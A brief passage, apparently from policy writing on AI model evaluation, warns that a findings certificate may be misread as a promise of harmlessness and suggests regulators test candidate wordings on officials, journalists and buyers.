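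Some readers will still take a findings certificate as a promise that the model is harmless. Before adopting any wording, a regulator could find out how many do by showing several versions to officials, journalists and buyers and asking each what the model has been shown to be unable to do.
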